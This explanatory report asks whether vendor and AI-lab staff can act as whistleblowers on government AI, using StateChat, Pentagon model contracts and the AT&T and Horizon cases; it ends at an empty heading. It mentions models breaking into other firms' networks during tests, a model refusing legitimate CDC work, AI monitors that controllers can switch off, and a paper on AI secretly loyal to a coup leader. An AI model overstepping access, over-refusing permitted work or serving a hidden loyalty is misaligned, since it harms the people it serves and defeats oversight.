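# Contractors and AI Company Staff as Whistleblowers on Government AI

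## What watchdog role did career officials play, and who runs government AI now?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by a person inside the organisation responsible for it. In the United States government, career officials have long been best placed to do this. Agencies employ them directly, and they keep their jobs when elected leaders change. Agencies now give part of these officials' work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and private firms help build most of the systems whose origin the agencies report. Whether those firms' staff could replace officials as a check on misuse depends on what the officials' role involved.

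### The parts of the role

Suppose a manager at a benefits agency orders a claims examiner to reject every applicant from one town. The examiner sees both the order and the files, and has applied the eligibility rules for long enough to recognise that the order is wrong. There is a safe channel for reporting it, with somebody authorised to receive the report and a law against punishing the person who makes it. The examiner can also refuse to sign the rejections, or delay them, and the applicants keep their claims until somebody else signs. The examiner has a duty to the public as well as to the employer, because federal officials swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution, and ethics rules require them to report waste, fraud, abuse and corruption.

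An official may have some of these five parts (seeing, recognising, a safe channel, the power to refuse or delay, a public duty) without the others. An auditor may see everything but lack the power to stop any of it, and a clerk may be able to delay a payment without knowing why it is improper. Large agencies spread all five parts across thousands of people, so an improper order had to pass through many of them. It is hard to measure how well this worked, because there is no record of the orders managers never gave for fear of exposure.

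### What the law protects an official for reporting

In 1978, Congress banned reprisal against officials who report misconduct, and it strengthened the ban in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Reprisal means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for a disclosure. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (2018) describes it as one of the "prohibited personnel practices", which are actions that managers may not take with their power over jobs and pay. The law protects reports of five things: a breach of the law or of an agency's rules; gross mismanagement; gross waste of public money; abuse of official power; or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Officials need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true, even if it turns out to be wrong, according to USTDA's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a federal trade agency's guide for its staff.

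The Act defines a disclosure broadly, covering any "formal or informal communication or transmission", according to the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. It excludes communications about lawful policy decisions, unless the official reasonably believes that they are evidence of one of the five subjects. The Act therefore protects an official who reasonably believes that the agency is carrying out a benefit cut unlawfully and says so, but not one who only calls the cut foolish. This exclusion is relevant to an old complaint about the watchdog role, that unelected staff can use it to obstruct policies that voters chose.

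Of the five standards, only the danger standard does not require that anyone did something wrong. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that moving officers to guard monuments had left parks and parkways short of patrols. The Interior Department dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board had applied the wrong test to her warning, and pointed to how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. The case went back to the board, the court ruled again in 2010, and the board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not required a catastrophe before an official may speak.

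The Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board enforce these protections. The Special Counsel investigates complaints of reprisal and can ask the board to put a dismissal on hold, order a remedy such as reinstatement, or discipline the manager. It also receives whistleblowers' disclosures and, under the powers set out in title 5 on govinfo, forwards them where appropriate to the Attorney General or the head of the agency. The board works much like a court, and officials can bring their own reprisal case there once the Special Counsel has closed the complaint or let 120 days pass.

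Officials' formal protections have also come under strain in practice. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported that Virginia Democrats introduced the bill while the administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements, which forbid a person to reveal specified information. The same week, former U.S. pardon attorney Liz Oyer, dismissed in 2025, went to court to get her job back. She called the board responsible for ruling on her claims "a dead end" and said it had repeatedly failed to rule.

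Leaking, slow-walking and whistleblowing are different acts, though people often confuse them. Leaking means passing information outside authorised channels, usually to a journalist and usually in secret. It can overlap with protected whistleblowing, as when Chambers spoke to a newspaper under her own name and won her case. Whether a disclosure is protected depends mostly on the kind of information. OpenJurist's *5 USC 2302* removes protection where a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order keeps the material secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. An official with classified evidence of a crime may still take it to the Special Counsel or to an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, but not to a reporter.

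An official can slow-walk an order without disclosing anything, by asking for one more legal opinion or letting the file sit until the order lapses. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate, and Walters locked it in a safe. Walters was a political appointee, but career officials can use the same method. The law protects an official who openly refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation, but it has no general protection for delay.

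### The people around one system

StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, gives an idea of who is now involved in a government AI system. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool of money for computing projects, put $18.2 million into it. According to TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the chatbot has reached 62,000 employees and saves its users an average of two hours a week. Most of its work is research and drafting, but some is closer to judgment. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) described a plan to have StateChat pick the members of the panels that decide on Foreign Service promotions.

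Nextgov/FCW's *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024) names the firms involved at the start of the U.S. State Department's chatbot project. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes the in-house team and its outside partners, including four major AI laboratories, two universities and three federal fellowship programmes.

| Role | Work | At StateChat | Who employs the person |
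|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | OpenAI in 2024, later Anthropic, OpenAI again from March 2026 | An AI company (developer staff) |
| Cloud host | Runs the computers on which the model works | Microsoft's Azure service in 2024 | A private firm, under contract or subcontract |
| Integrator | Connects the model to the agency's data and screens | Palantir | A contractor |
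| Maintenance contractor | Watches and corrects the system in use | Deloitte, analysing prompts and responses | A contractor |
| Outside tester | Audits whether the system works as intended | Bright Star | A contractor |
| Temporary technology fellow | Brings scarce skills for a fixed term | People from the fellowship programmes | Usually the government, for a year or two |
| Agency team | Sets the purpose, the rules and the priorities | The department's Center for Analytics | Mainly the agency |
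| Agency user | Puts questions and acts on the answers | Diplomats and other staff | The agency |

The people in these posts change. In February 2026 President Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported from an internal document that the State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within weeks. As a result, the chatbot's data ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025, and Anthropic's staff lost whatever view they had of StateChat.

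Fellows are a mixed case. The Center for Analytics hosted the project described in the U.S. Digital Corps' *Breaking down data silos by launching the State Enterprise Data Catalog*, and a newer programme, the U.S. Tech Force, brings in people from industry and elsewhere to serve in the federal government for two years. A fellow on the government's payroll has an official's protection while the job lasts, but then leaves with what they learned, quite possibly for one of the firms in the table.

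### How much the government uses AI, and who supplies it

Civilian agencies must list their uses of AI for the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees management across the executive branch. The latest inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the rise at 105 percent in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent. The figures differ because Government Executive started from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings started from about 2,130, judging by its percentages. Some of the growth comes from better reporting and some from NASA, whose list grew by roughly 2,260 percent, according to FedScoop.

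Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counted 1,818 entries in the inventory that agencies had deployed or piloted, about half the total. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning their output is the principal basis for a consequential outcome, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency controls their risks. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check these systems using the public record.

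The inventory is less complete on suppliers, since agencies described the origin of only about 1,600 of the 3,611 uses. Contractors had built about 63 percent of these, alone or together with agency staff. Among systems in full deployment, the share was 72 percent. The share across the whole inventory could be much higher or lower, but in the known cases agencies do more of their own building at the trial stage, and the systems they put into full use usually involve a contractor. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries.

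Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) examined 1,743 AI contracts. Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate their total value, as IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* notes, yet 87 percent of vendors hold only one or two contracts. A potential whistleblower may therefore work for a large defence contractor or for a small firm that depends on one agency's goodwill. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that the government has committed $7.2 billion under such contracts, which could grow to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of the larger sum, but it and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the public inventory of AI uses.

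Agencies have few AI specialists of their own to oversee these suppliers. Brookings reported in April 2026 that it had found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise. It suspected that the staff cuts of early 2025 had removed many recent AI hires, who were the easiest to dismiss. GAO, Congress's audit office, says that long-standing problems in government purchasing recur with AI, including the difficulty of monitoring a vendor's performance and obtaining rights to the data.

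### The substitution thesis

These facts can support an argument that might be called the substitution thesis. Government misconduct has always needed people to carry it out, and those people were its witnesses. When software does the task instead, those witnesses are gone, and knowledge of how the task is done passes to the people who choose the model, write its instructions, set the score at which it rejects a claim, read its logs and fix its faults. If they work for private firms, and the agency lacks both the specialists and the data rights to check for itself, they are the last people who can explain from the inside what the government is doing.

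In 2013, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency hired Fast Enterprises, for $47 million, to design and run a system with automated fraud detection. Over the next two years, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An examiner ordinarily decides whether a claim looks fraudulent, and can be asked for reasons. In Michigan, much of the explanation lay in software that a contractor had designed and was running. The firm's staff were therefore among the people who could have noticed the errors, though the case does not establish that any of them did.

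At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, said cuts to staff and resources had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration*, a catalogue by the Revolving Door Project, includes the replacement of fired federal workers with AI. The project is an advocacy group critical of the trend.

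The thesis is too strong as a description of the present. Half of the listed uses had not even reached a pilot, and only about one in eight is high-impact. StateChat assists tens of thousands of officials, each of whom still knows what they asked it to do and why. People wrongly accused by a system are also witnesses, though only to the result. Rojas's own account also poses a difficulty, because the cuts had removed contract support along with staff. An agency that automates to save money may therefore end up with nobody watching, either at the firm or in the agency. The thesis fits best where a contractor runs a deployed system that decides cases in bulk. Such systems exist and will probably become more common.

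Even there, it mainly concerns the ability to see, and perhaps recognise, what is wrong. Automation does not give an engineer a safe channel for reporting, the power to refuse or an official's oath. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues stress. If an examiner and a vendor's engineer reported the same fault, the examiner could take a reprisal case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the engineer would have to look for another law.

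## What can vendor staff see of an agency's use of AI?

Vendor staff work for the private firms that build, host, integrate or maintain government AI. They can report misuse only if they can see some trace of it. The main traces are the prompt (the text or file a user sends to the model), the output (the model's response), and the log (a stored record of the exchange or of details such as the user and the time). Who can read these depends mostly on whose computers run the model and what the contract allows. The table shows who can usually read them in four arrangements, though a contract can change any entry.

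| Where the model runs | What developer staff can see | Who else may see prompts and logs | What usually stays hidden from vendor staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | Prompts and outputs, for as long as the retention terms allow | Integrators, for traffic through their own software | What the agency does with the answer |
| A government cloud that a third party runs | Little or nothing, unless the agency shares it | Host, integrator and maintenance staff, as far as their contracts allow | The agency's use of the answer, and any data the contract puts off limits |
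| The agency's own machines | Nothing | Contractors who install or maintain the system | Everything, if officials maintain it themselves |
| A classified network | Nothing at Anthropic; more at OpenAI, by its own account | Contractor employees with security clearances | The mission, beyond what each person needs to know |

### From the developer's cloud to the agency's own machines

An agency that uses a developer's ordinary commercial service sends its prompts to computers the developer controls, where automatic checks run on them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit in which Anthropic challenged its exclusion from government work, the commercial version of its model Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 this version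 refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with partner firms and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Such refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but they also give the developer a reason to find out what its customer is trying to do.

Retention terms limit what the developer can see. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for firms building on its models let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Thirty days may be long enough to catch one dangerous request, but it is too short to show that an agency has spent a year rejecting one group's applications, unless somebody was already looking for that pattern.

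The developer sees much less when a third party runs the model in a cloud certified for government data. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Neither side disputed before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic only provides the model there. The company cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after deployment. A safeguard records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it, while Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests.

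As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for these platforms allowed the department to use Claude for the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described the policy as a "purely contractual" limit, because the company could not enforce it technically and had no direct view of how the department used the model. Anthropic's staff might therefore never learn of a violation.

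The company had a strong motive to stress how little it could see, since the government had accused it of keeping a back door into military systems. But the government had a motive to show that the company could see more, and still offered no evidence against the company's account. That makes the account more reliable than a company's description of its own product would normally be.

Staff at other vendors may see what the developer cannot. Scientific American notes that Claude first reached classified systems in late 2024 through a Palantir platform, so a second firm's engineers stood between Anthropic and the users. Fortune (2026) describes a market of such intermediaries, including Ask Sage, whose platform thousands of Defense Department teams use. These firms help agencies run commercial models on confidential data without exposing it to the wrong people. That protects the public's information,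 but it also removes the developer's staff as potential witnesses. Deloitte analyzed StateChat's prompts and responses, which probably gave its staff a fuller picture of the chatbot's use than the developer had. This pattern also fits one official's account in the Anthropic lawsuit, which says an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation and raised it with a software vendor that supported the department's operations.

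An agency can also install a model on computers it owns if it has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Prompts then don't have to leave those computers, and the developer may not know that the agency uses its model. The people who maintain the installation can see how the agency uses the model, and they may be contractor employees or officials. The Defense Department has an agreement with Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI, but this doesn't show that the department installs models this way.

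The most isolated installations are on edge devices, which are hardware in the field, such as drones, that can run a model without connecting to a central computer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites an August 2026 report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips. A firm that only sold the chips would have no prompts or logs to inspect.

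### Classified networks

Secrecy rules limit who may look at a classified system, but the system may run on a company's cloud or the government's own machines. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its labels for classified environments. The department's stated purposes include combining data and supporting decisions in complex operations (Breaking Defense, 2026). Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the Defense Secretary that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use".

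Google's deal with the Pentagon shows how hard it is to establish what a firm can see. The Next Web reports that on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, Google cannot see the queries, the outputs or the decisions people make with them. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a company spokesperson saying that Google provides access to its models "including on Google infrastructure". Both accounts can be true, because a firm can own the computers and still have no right or practical means to read what passes through them. The deal also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

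More than 600 Google employees had urged the company to refuse classified work, partly on the grounds that they could not see it. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Fortune (2026) that staff were questioning whether the military would use their systems in ways they considered dangerous and could not see or verify. These employees build the model and know its weaknesses better than almost anyone, so they can warn about what it might do on a classified network. They would need someone with access to that network to tell them what it had done.

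### What "in the loop" means in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI has promised more visibility than this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers helping the government" and "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" among the company's safeguards. Cleared staff may handle secret information, and forward-deployed engineers work alongside the customer. OpenAI keeps the model in the cloud instead of supplying it for edge devices, and it runs the "safety stack", the protections around the model, which include classifiers that check prompts or outputs for signs of forbidden use. The company expects this design to let it verify independently that the department is respecting three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons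 and no high-stakes automated decisions.

In discussions of military AI, a human "in the loop" usually means a person who approves an action before the machine takes it. OpenAI's statement supports a weaker reading, in which its engineers help the government and its researchers "help improve systems over time". It gives neither group the power to approve military requests and does not commit anyone to reading prompts. Still, a company that runs its own classifiers should receive at least some of the warnings that Anthropic cannot get from Claude Gov. How much a person sees depends on who may open a flagged prompt, which the statement does not specify.

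The published contract language covers surveillance and weapons, but the promise about staff appears only in OpenAI's description. The Intercept later obtained parts of the contract through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, in places that can include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyberspace. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. If OpenAI's researchers have a contractual right to inspect the department's use, that section is a likely place for it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had yet to hand over their contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

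OpenAI updated its statement on 2 March. It added a ban on the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. It kept the promise about cleared staff. Since then, it has become less clear what the contract says. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a version that called for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the text was a draft and that it rejected the clause. In July, Warren was still asking whether OpenAI's terms in May matched those of February. An engineer who suspected a breach would need to know which text was final before saying that a use was forbidden.

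### Seeing a query without the decision

Suppose an analyst asks a model to list every phone in a database that spent Tuesday night at a certain address. A vendor's engineer who can read the log sees the request and the list. The log might not include the resident's name, the legal authority for the search or what later happened to the phones' owners. The same request could be part of a lawful search for a foreign agent or the unlawful surveillance of a journalist.

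OpenAI's contract forbids intentional domestic surveillance and "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and it bars the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. To recognise a breach, a reader of the log would have to know what the user intended and which law applied, and the log doesn't show either. Government data purchases make this harder still. As Warren points out, the Defense Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, so the presence of an American in a query would not show that anyone had set out to track one.

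A missile strike in Iran shows how little a vendor may know about the use of its models. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children. The Pentagon has not publicly claimed responsibility, though several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the American command in the region was using Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on Claude and other tools to propose targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought it had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know whether the military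 had followed the principle without knowing how it had used the models, which seems right. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude played any part in choosing the school.

Palantir's staff were presumably closer to the system than Anthropic's, but even someone who could see a target appear on a list might not know what intelligence lay behind it, whether a lawyer had reviewed it or what the missile hit. There was also little time, since American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every minute and a half. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has asked whether a thousand targets produced this way are the right ones. An engineer would need facts from outside the software to answer him.

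Some vendor staff receive more context. The 2025 agreements that The Intercept obtained allow the Defense Department to brief Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on operational missions and threats, and on its plans for adopting AI. An engineer stationed at a command will also hear conversations and complaints that never enter a log, and may be in nearly the same position as the claims examiner who sees both the order and the files. But the briefings are meant to help the companies design the technology, and the department chooses what to include, so they probably won't reveal an unlawful operation.

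The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to monitor systems that private firms own. Officials may know the purpose of a task but be unable to tell why the software gave a particular answer, while vendor staff can examine the answer without knowing the purpose. In such cases neither group can recognise misuse alone, and a rule that stops them talking to each other helps keep it hidden.

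### When AI also does the vendor's work

Even where a firm has the right to read prompts, there are too many for people to read. According to Warren's letter, more than 1.3 million Defense Department employees sent tens of millions of prompts in the first five months of the department's wider use of AI tools. If "tens of millions" means only 20 million, that is about 130,000 a day. At one prompt a minute, more than 270 people would have to work eight hours each to read one day's prompts. Department staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one, and these can generate records of their own.

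A firm that wants to monitor use on this scale needs software to select the few cases a person will review. If the software doesn't recognise a case of misuse, it may be that no one at the firm sees it, even though the evidence is in the log. The software's reports also go only to the people its designers chose, who in Claude Gov's case do not include Anthropic's staff.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse to take part. If AI can do that work, a small group no longer needs their cooperation. They are particularly concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They are writing about the overthrow of governments,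 but their reasoning also applies to lesser abuses and to the staff of AI companies. That reasoning would undermine the substitution thesis, because AI agents could take over the engineers' work next, and then the officials' knowledge might not pass to anyone.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still decide what the code is for, and someone who supervises ten agents may understand a system as well as someone who once wrote it alone, so this does not mean that most of the witnesses have gone. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how many people monitor customers, because a firm could automate nearly all its programming and keep a large team reviewing flagged prompts, or automate the reviews and keep its programmers. The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* is strongest for future systems that can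 install, monitor and repair themselves with only a few senior people giving instructions.

AI monitors could in principle make up for some of the missing people, since they can read every prompt and do not get tired, but they may not be reliable enough. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that she doubted the laboratories were fit to help build guardrails, citing their own disclosures that models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Even if a monitor works perfectly, whoever controls it can switch it off or redirect it, with no colleague nearby to notice.

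### A few people with a wider view

A small group with access to central records might see more than any single official ever did, which is the best reply to the worry about numbers. In a paper-based benefits agency, each examiner knows the files on one desk. A manager who wanted to reject every applicant from one town could divide the cases among many examiners, so that none saw enough rejections to become suspicious. If one AI system handles all the claims, the whole pattern is in one set of records, and an engineer could find it with a single search.

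Defence work is moving towards this kind of concentration. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), 3 million civilian and military personnel use the Defense Department's shared AI platform. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported in August that the department had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. No official in the old system could have looked across the daily work of so many people. A host may also learn something from how much storage and computing a customer buys, without reading any content. Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud, for example, relied on the company's own business records.

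Vendor staff can look for patterns across an agency's use of AI only if the firm or the agency keeps the records and lets somebody search them. The arrangement for Claude Gov gives Anthropic no such access. OpenAI's cloud-only design could allow it, but its published terms do not establish that any employee may search the department's prompts for patterns of abuse. Keeping such access rare makes sense, because a person who can search the questions of millions of officials is a serious privacy and espionage risk. But when only five employees can open a log, their employer can quickly work out which of them reported what was in it.

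## Have vendor staff exposed government misuse before?

Vendor staff have exposed mass surveillance and wrongful prosecutions by public bodies, but slowly, and the two whose names are public spoke out only after leaving the firm. Three cases are documented well enough to compare. In 2006 a retired AT&T technician revealed equipment for government surveillance. In 2015 a former Fujitsu engineer contradicted the British Post Office about its accounting software. In 2025 unnamed sources told reporters how Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's cloud. Only the Microsoft case involves AI, but in all three, people working for a private firm saw something about a public body that outsiders could not.

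### Mark Klein and the locked room at AT&T

Mark Klein tested circuits and maintained network equipment for AT&T for more than 22 years. In Frontline's *Mark Klein*, a 2007 interview for American public television, he said he opened the office door in the summer of 2002 to a visitor from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In January 2003 he toured another AT&T building, on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where workmen were finishing a room that ordinary technicians could not enter. AT&T transferred him there that October to oversee the building's internet equipment.

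A colleague about to retire then showed Klein a cabinet of optical splitters. Internet traffic crosses a fibre-optic cable as pulses of laser light, and a splitter divides the light to send the same signal down two cables. One copy went on to its destination and the other went down a floor to the locked room. Klein found wiring documents which showed that AT&T had installed the splitters on 16 high-speed links with other networks in February 2003. The copies therefore included messages from people who were not AT&T customers. An equipment list also included a Narus device, built to sift large volumes of traffic.

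Klein learned much of this because the splitters caused faults. They weakened the light, and circuits sometimes failed when he connected them. In his written evidence, reproduced in CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he argued that the cabinet was unnecessary for the circuits and made them work less well. When he called a technician elsewhere in the country about the problem, she mentioned the same trouble in Seattle, San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose.

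Klein entered the locked room once, for about two minutes, and saw ordinary-looking cabinets. He could show that AT&T was copying the traffic, but not what the NSA read or kept. The Bush administration said it was monitoring only communications with suspected terrorists. Klein replied that a splitter copies everything, so any selection had to happen afterwards. That is a good argument about collection, but it doesn't show how the agency used the copies. Similarly, a vendor's log may record a query without recording the decision that followed.

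Klein told nobody in authority because AT&T was planning to close his previous office and he did not want to give the company an excuse to dismiss him. He wrote down what he knew in January 2004, retired that May and put his notes in a drawer. In December 2005, *The New York Times* revealed that the government was eavesdropping without warrants, and officials threatened to prosecute anyone with a security clearance who said more. Unlike Edward Snowden, the contractor employee who leaked NSA files in 2013, Klein had never held a clearance, so he concluded that he was free to speak. According to a court brief for Klein published by EFF, AT&T never told him to treat his papers as classified.

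Klein brought his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with its own lawyers, on 20 January 2006, according to EFF's timeline. He also approached newspapers and wrote to members of Congress, none of whom had answered him by the time of the interview a year later. The *Los Angeles Times* dropped the story, and Klein heard that it did so after the director of national intelligence spoke to the head of the paper. *The New York Times* published a story. Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006) was among the April 2006 reports that carried his allegation of "vacuum-cleaner surveillance".

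EFF was suing AT&T for giving the NSA illegal access to its network, and Klein gave the court a sworn account in his *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2006). J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the Federal Communications Commission, interpreted Klein's papers for EFF. According to EFF's summary of his testimony, AT&T had probably diverted well over half of its purely domestic traffic. Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer insisted that EFF carry the papers by hand to a secure vault with its own fax machine, although AT&T's technicians had left copies lying around the office.

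AT&T said the law did not permit it to comment, and the government asked the judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. He refused in July 2006. Congress then considered giving telecom companies immunity, and E-Commerce Times' *AT&T Tech Paints Stark Picture of NSA Telecom Spying* reported that Klein travelled to Washington to argue against it. Congress passed the immunity provision in July 2008 as part of the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the company the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge dismissed the AT&T case in 2009.

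EFF had meanwhile sued the NSA. In that case Reid (2018), an expert on network engineering, relied on the description of the splitters that Klein had given twelve years earlier. The courts ended the second suit on secrecy grounds, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. Neither suit produced a ruling on whether the copying at Folsom Street was lawful. Klein was not punished, as he had already retired and the government did not prosecute him. His disclosure changed what the public knew within months, but the main legal change that followed protected the companies.

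### Richard Roll and the Post Office's software

The British Post Office is state-owned, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and supported. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay the apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many of them, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds between 1999 and 2015, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* recounts. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, but the authorities judged people by its output, which is also the danger with an automated fraud detector.

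Richard Roll worked from 2001 to 2004 in the Fujitsu team that handled the faults other support staff could not solve. He could see errors in the software and the data from individual branches. He also knew that engineers could change a branch's accounts from Fujitsu's offices, sometimes without the subpostmaster's knowledge. This was crucial to the prosecutions because it meant that someone other than the subpostmaster could have caused a shortfall, and defendants had a right to know that.

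Roll described this access on the BBC's *Panorama* programme in August 2015, eleven years after leaving the company. The Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's transactions remotely. It maintained that denial for more than three years, until 555 subpostmasters took the matter to the High Court. Roll gave evidence there in 2019. A Fujitsu manager had disputed his account in a witness statement, then had to correct the statement after Roll explained in more detail how engineers had inserted transactions at branch counters.

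The court had to decide, among other things, whether Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls and whether, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's summary, remote access was part of how the system operated. The subpostmasters won on both points in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019). The judge was troubled enough by what Fujitsu employees had told other courts that he sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The subpostmasters' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), wrote in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the case showed the importance of careful expert and factual evidence. Roll's memory of a job he had left 15 years earlier would have been much easier to dismiss without experts who could test it against Fujitsu's technical records.

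Other people at Fujitsu knew at least as much as Roll. Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer who had helped design Horizon, gave evidence for the Post Office in prosecutions. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. His case shows that an expert inside the vendor can end up supporting the public body's account in court, where a defendant has little chance of contradicting it. Fujitsu's European chief executive told members of Parliament in January 2024 that the company had known of bugs early on and had helped with the prosecutions.

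Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025, a decade after Roll's interview. He concluded that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, and that employees of both organisations knew its successor also had faults. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

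The remedies have also been slow. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024, after a television drama made the scandal a national cause. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", and Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that part of the contract to replace the system remained unsigned. Fujitsu could not dismiss Roll because he had left the company long before he spoke out. The delay harmed subpostmasters, some of whom had already served prison sentences by the time he appeared on television.

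### Microsoft and Unit 8200

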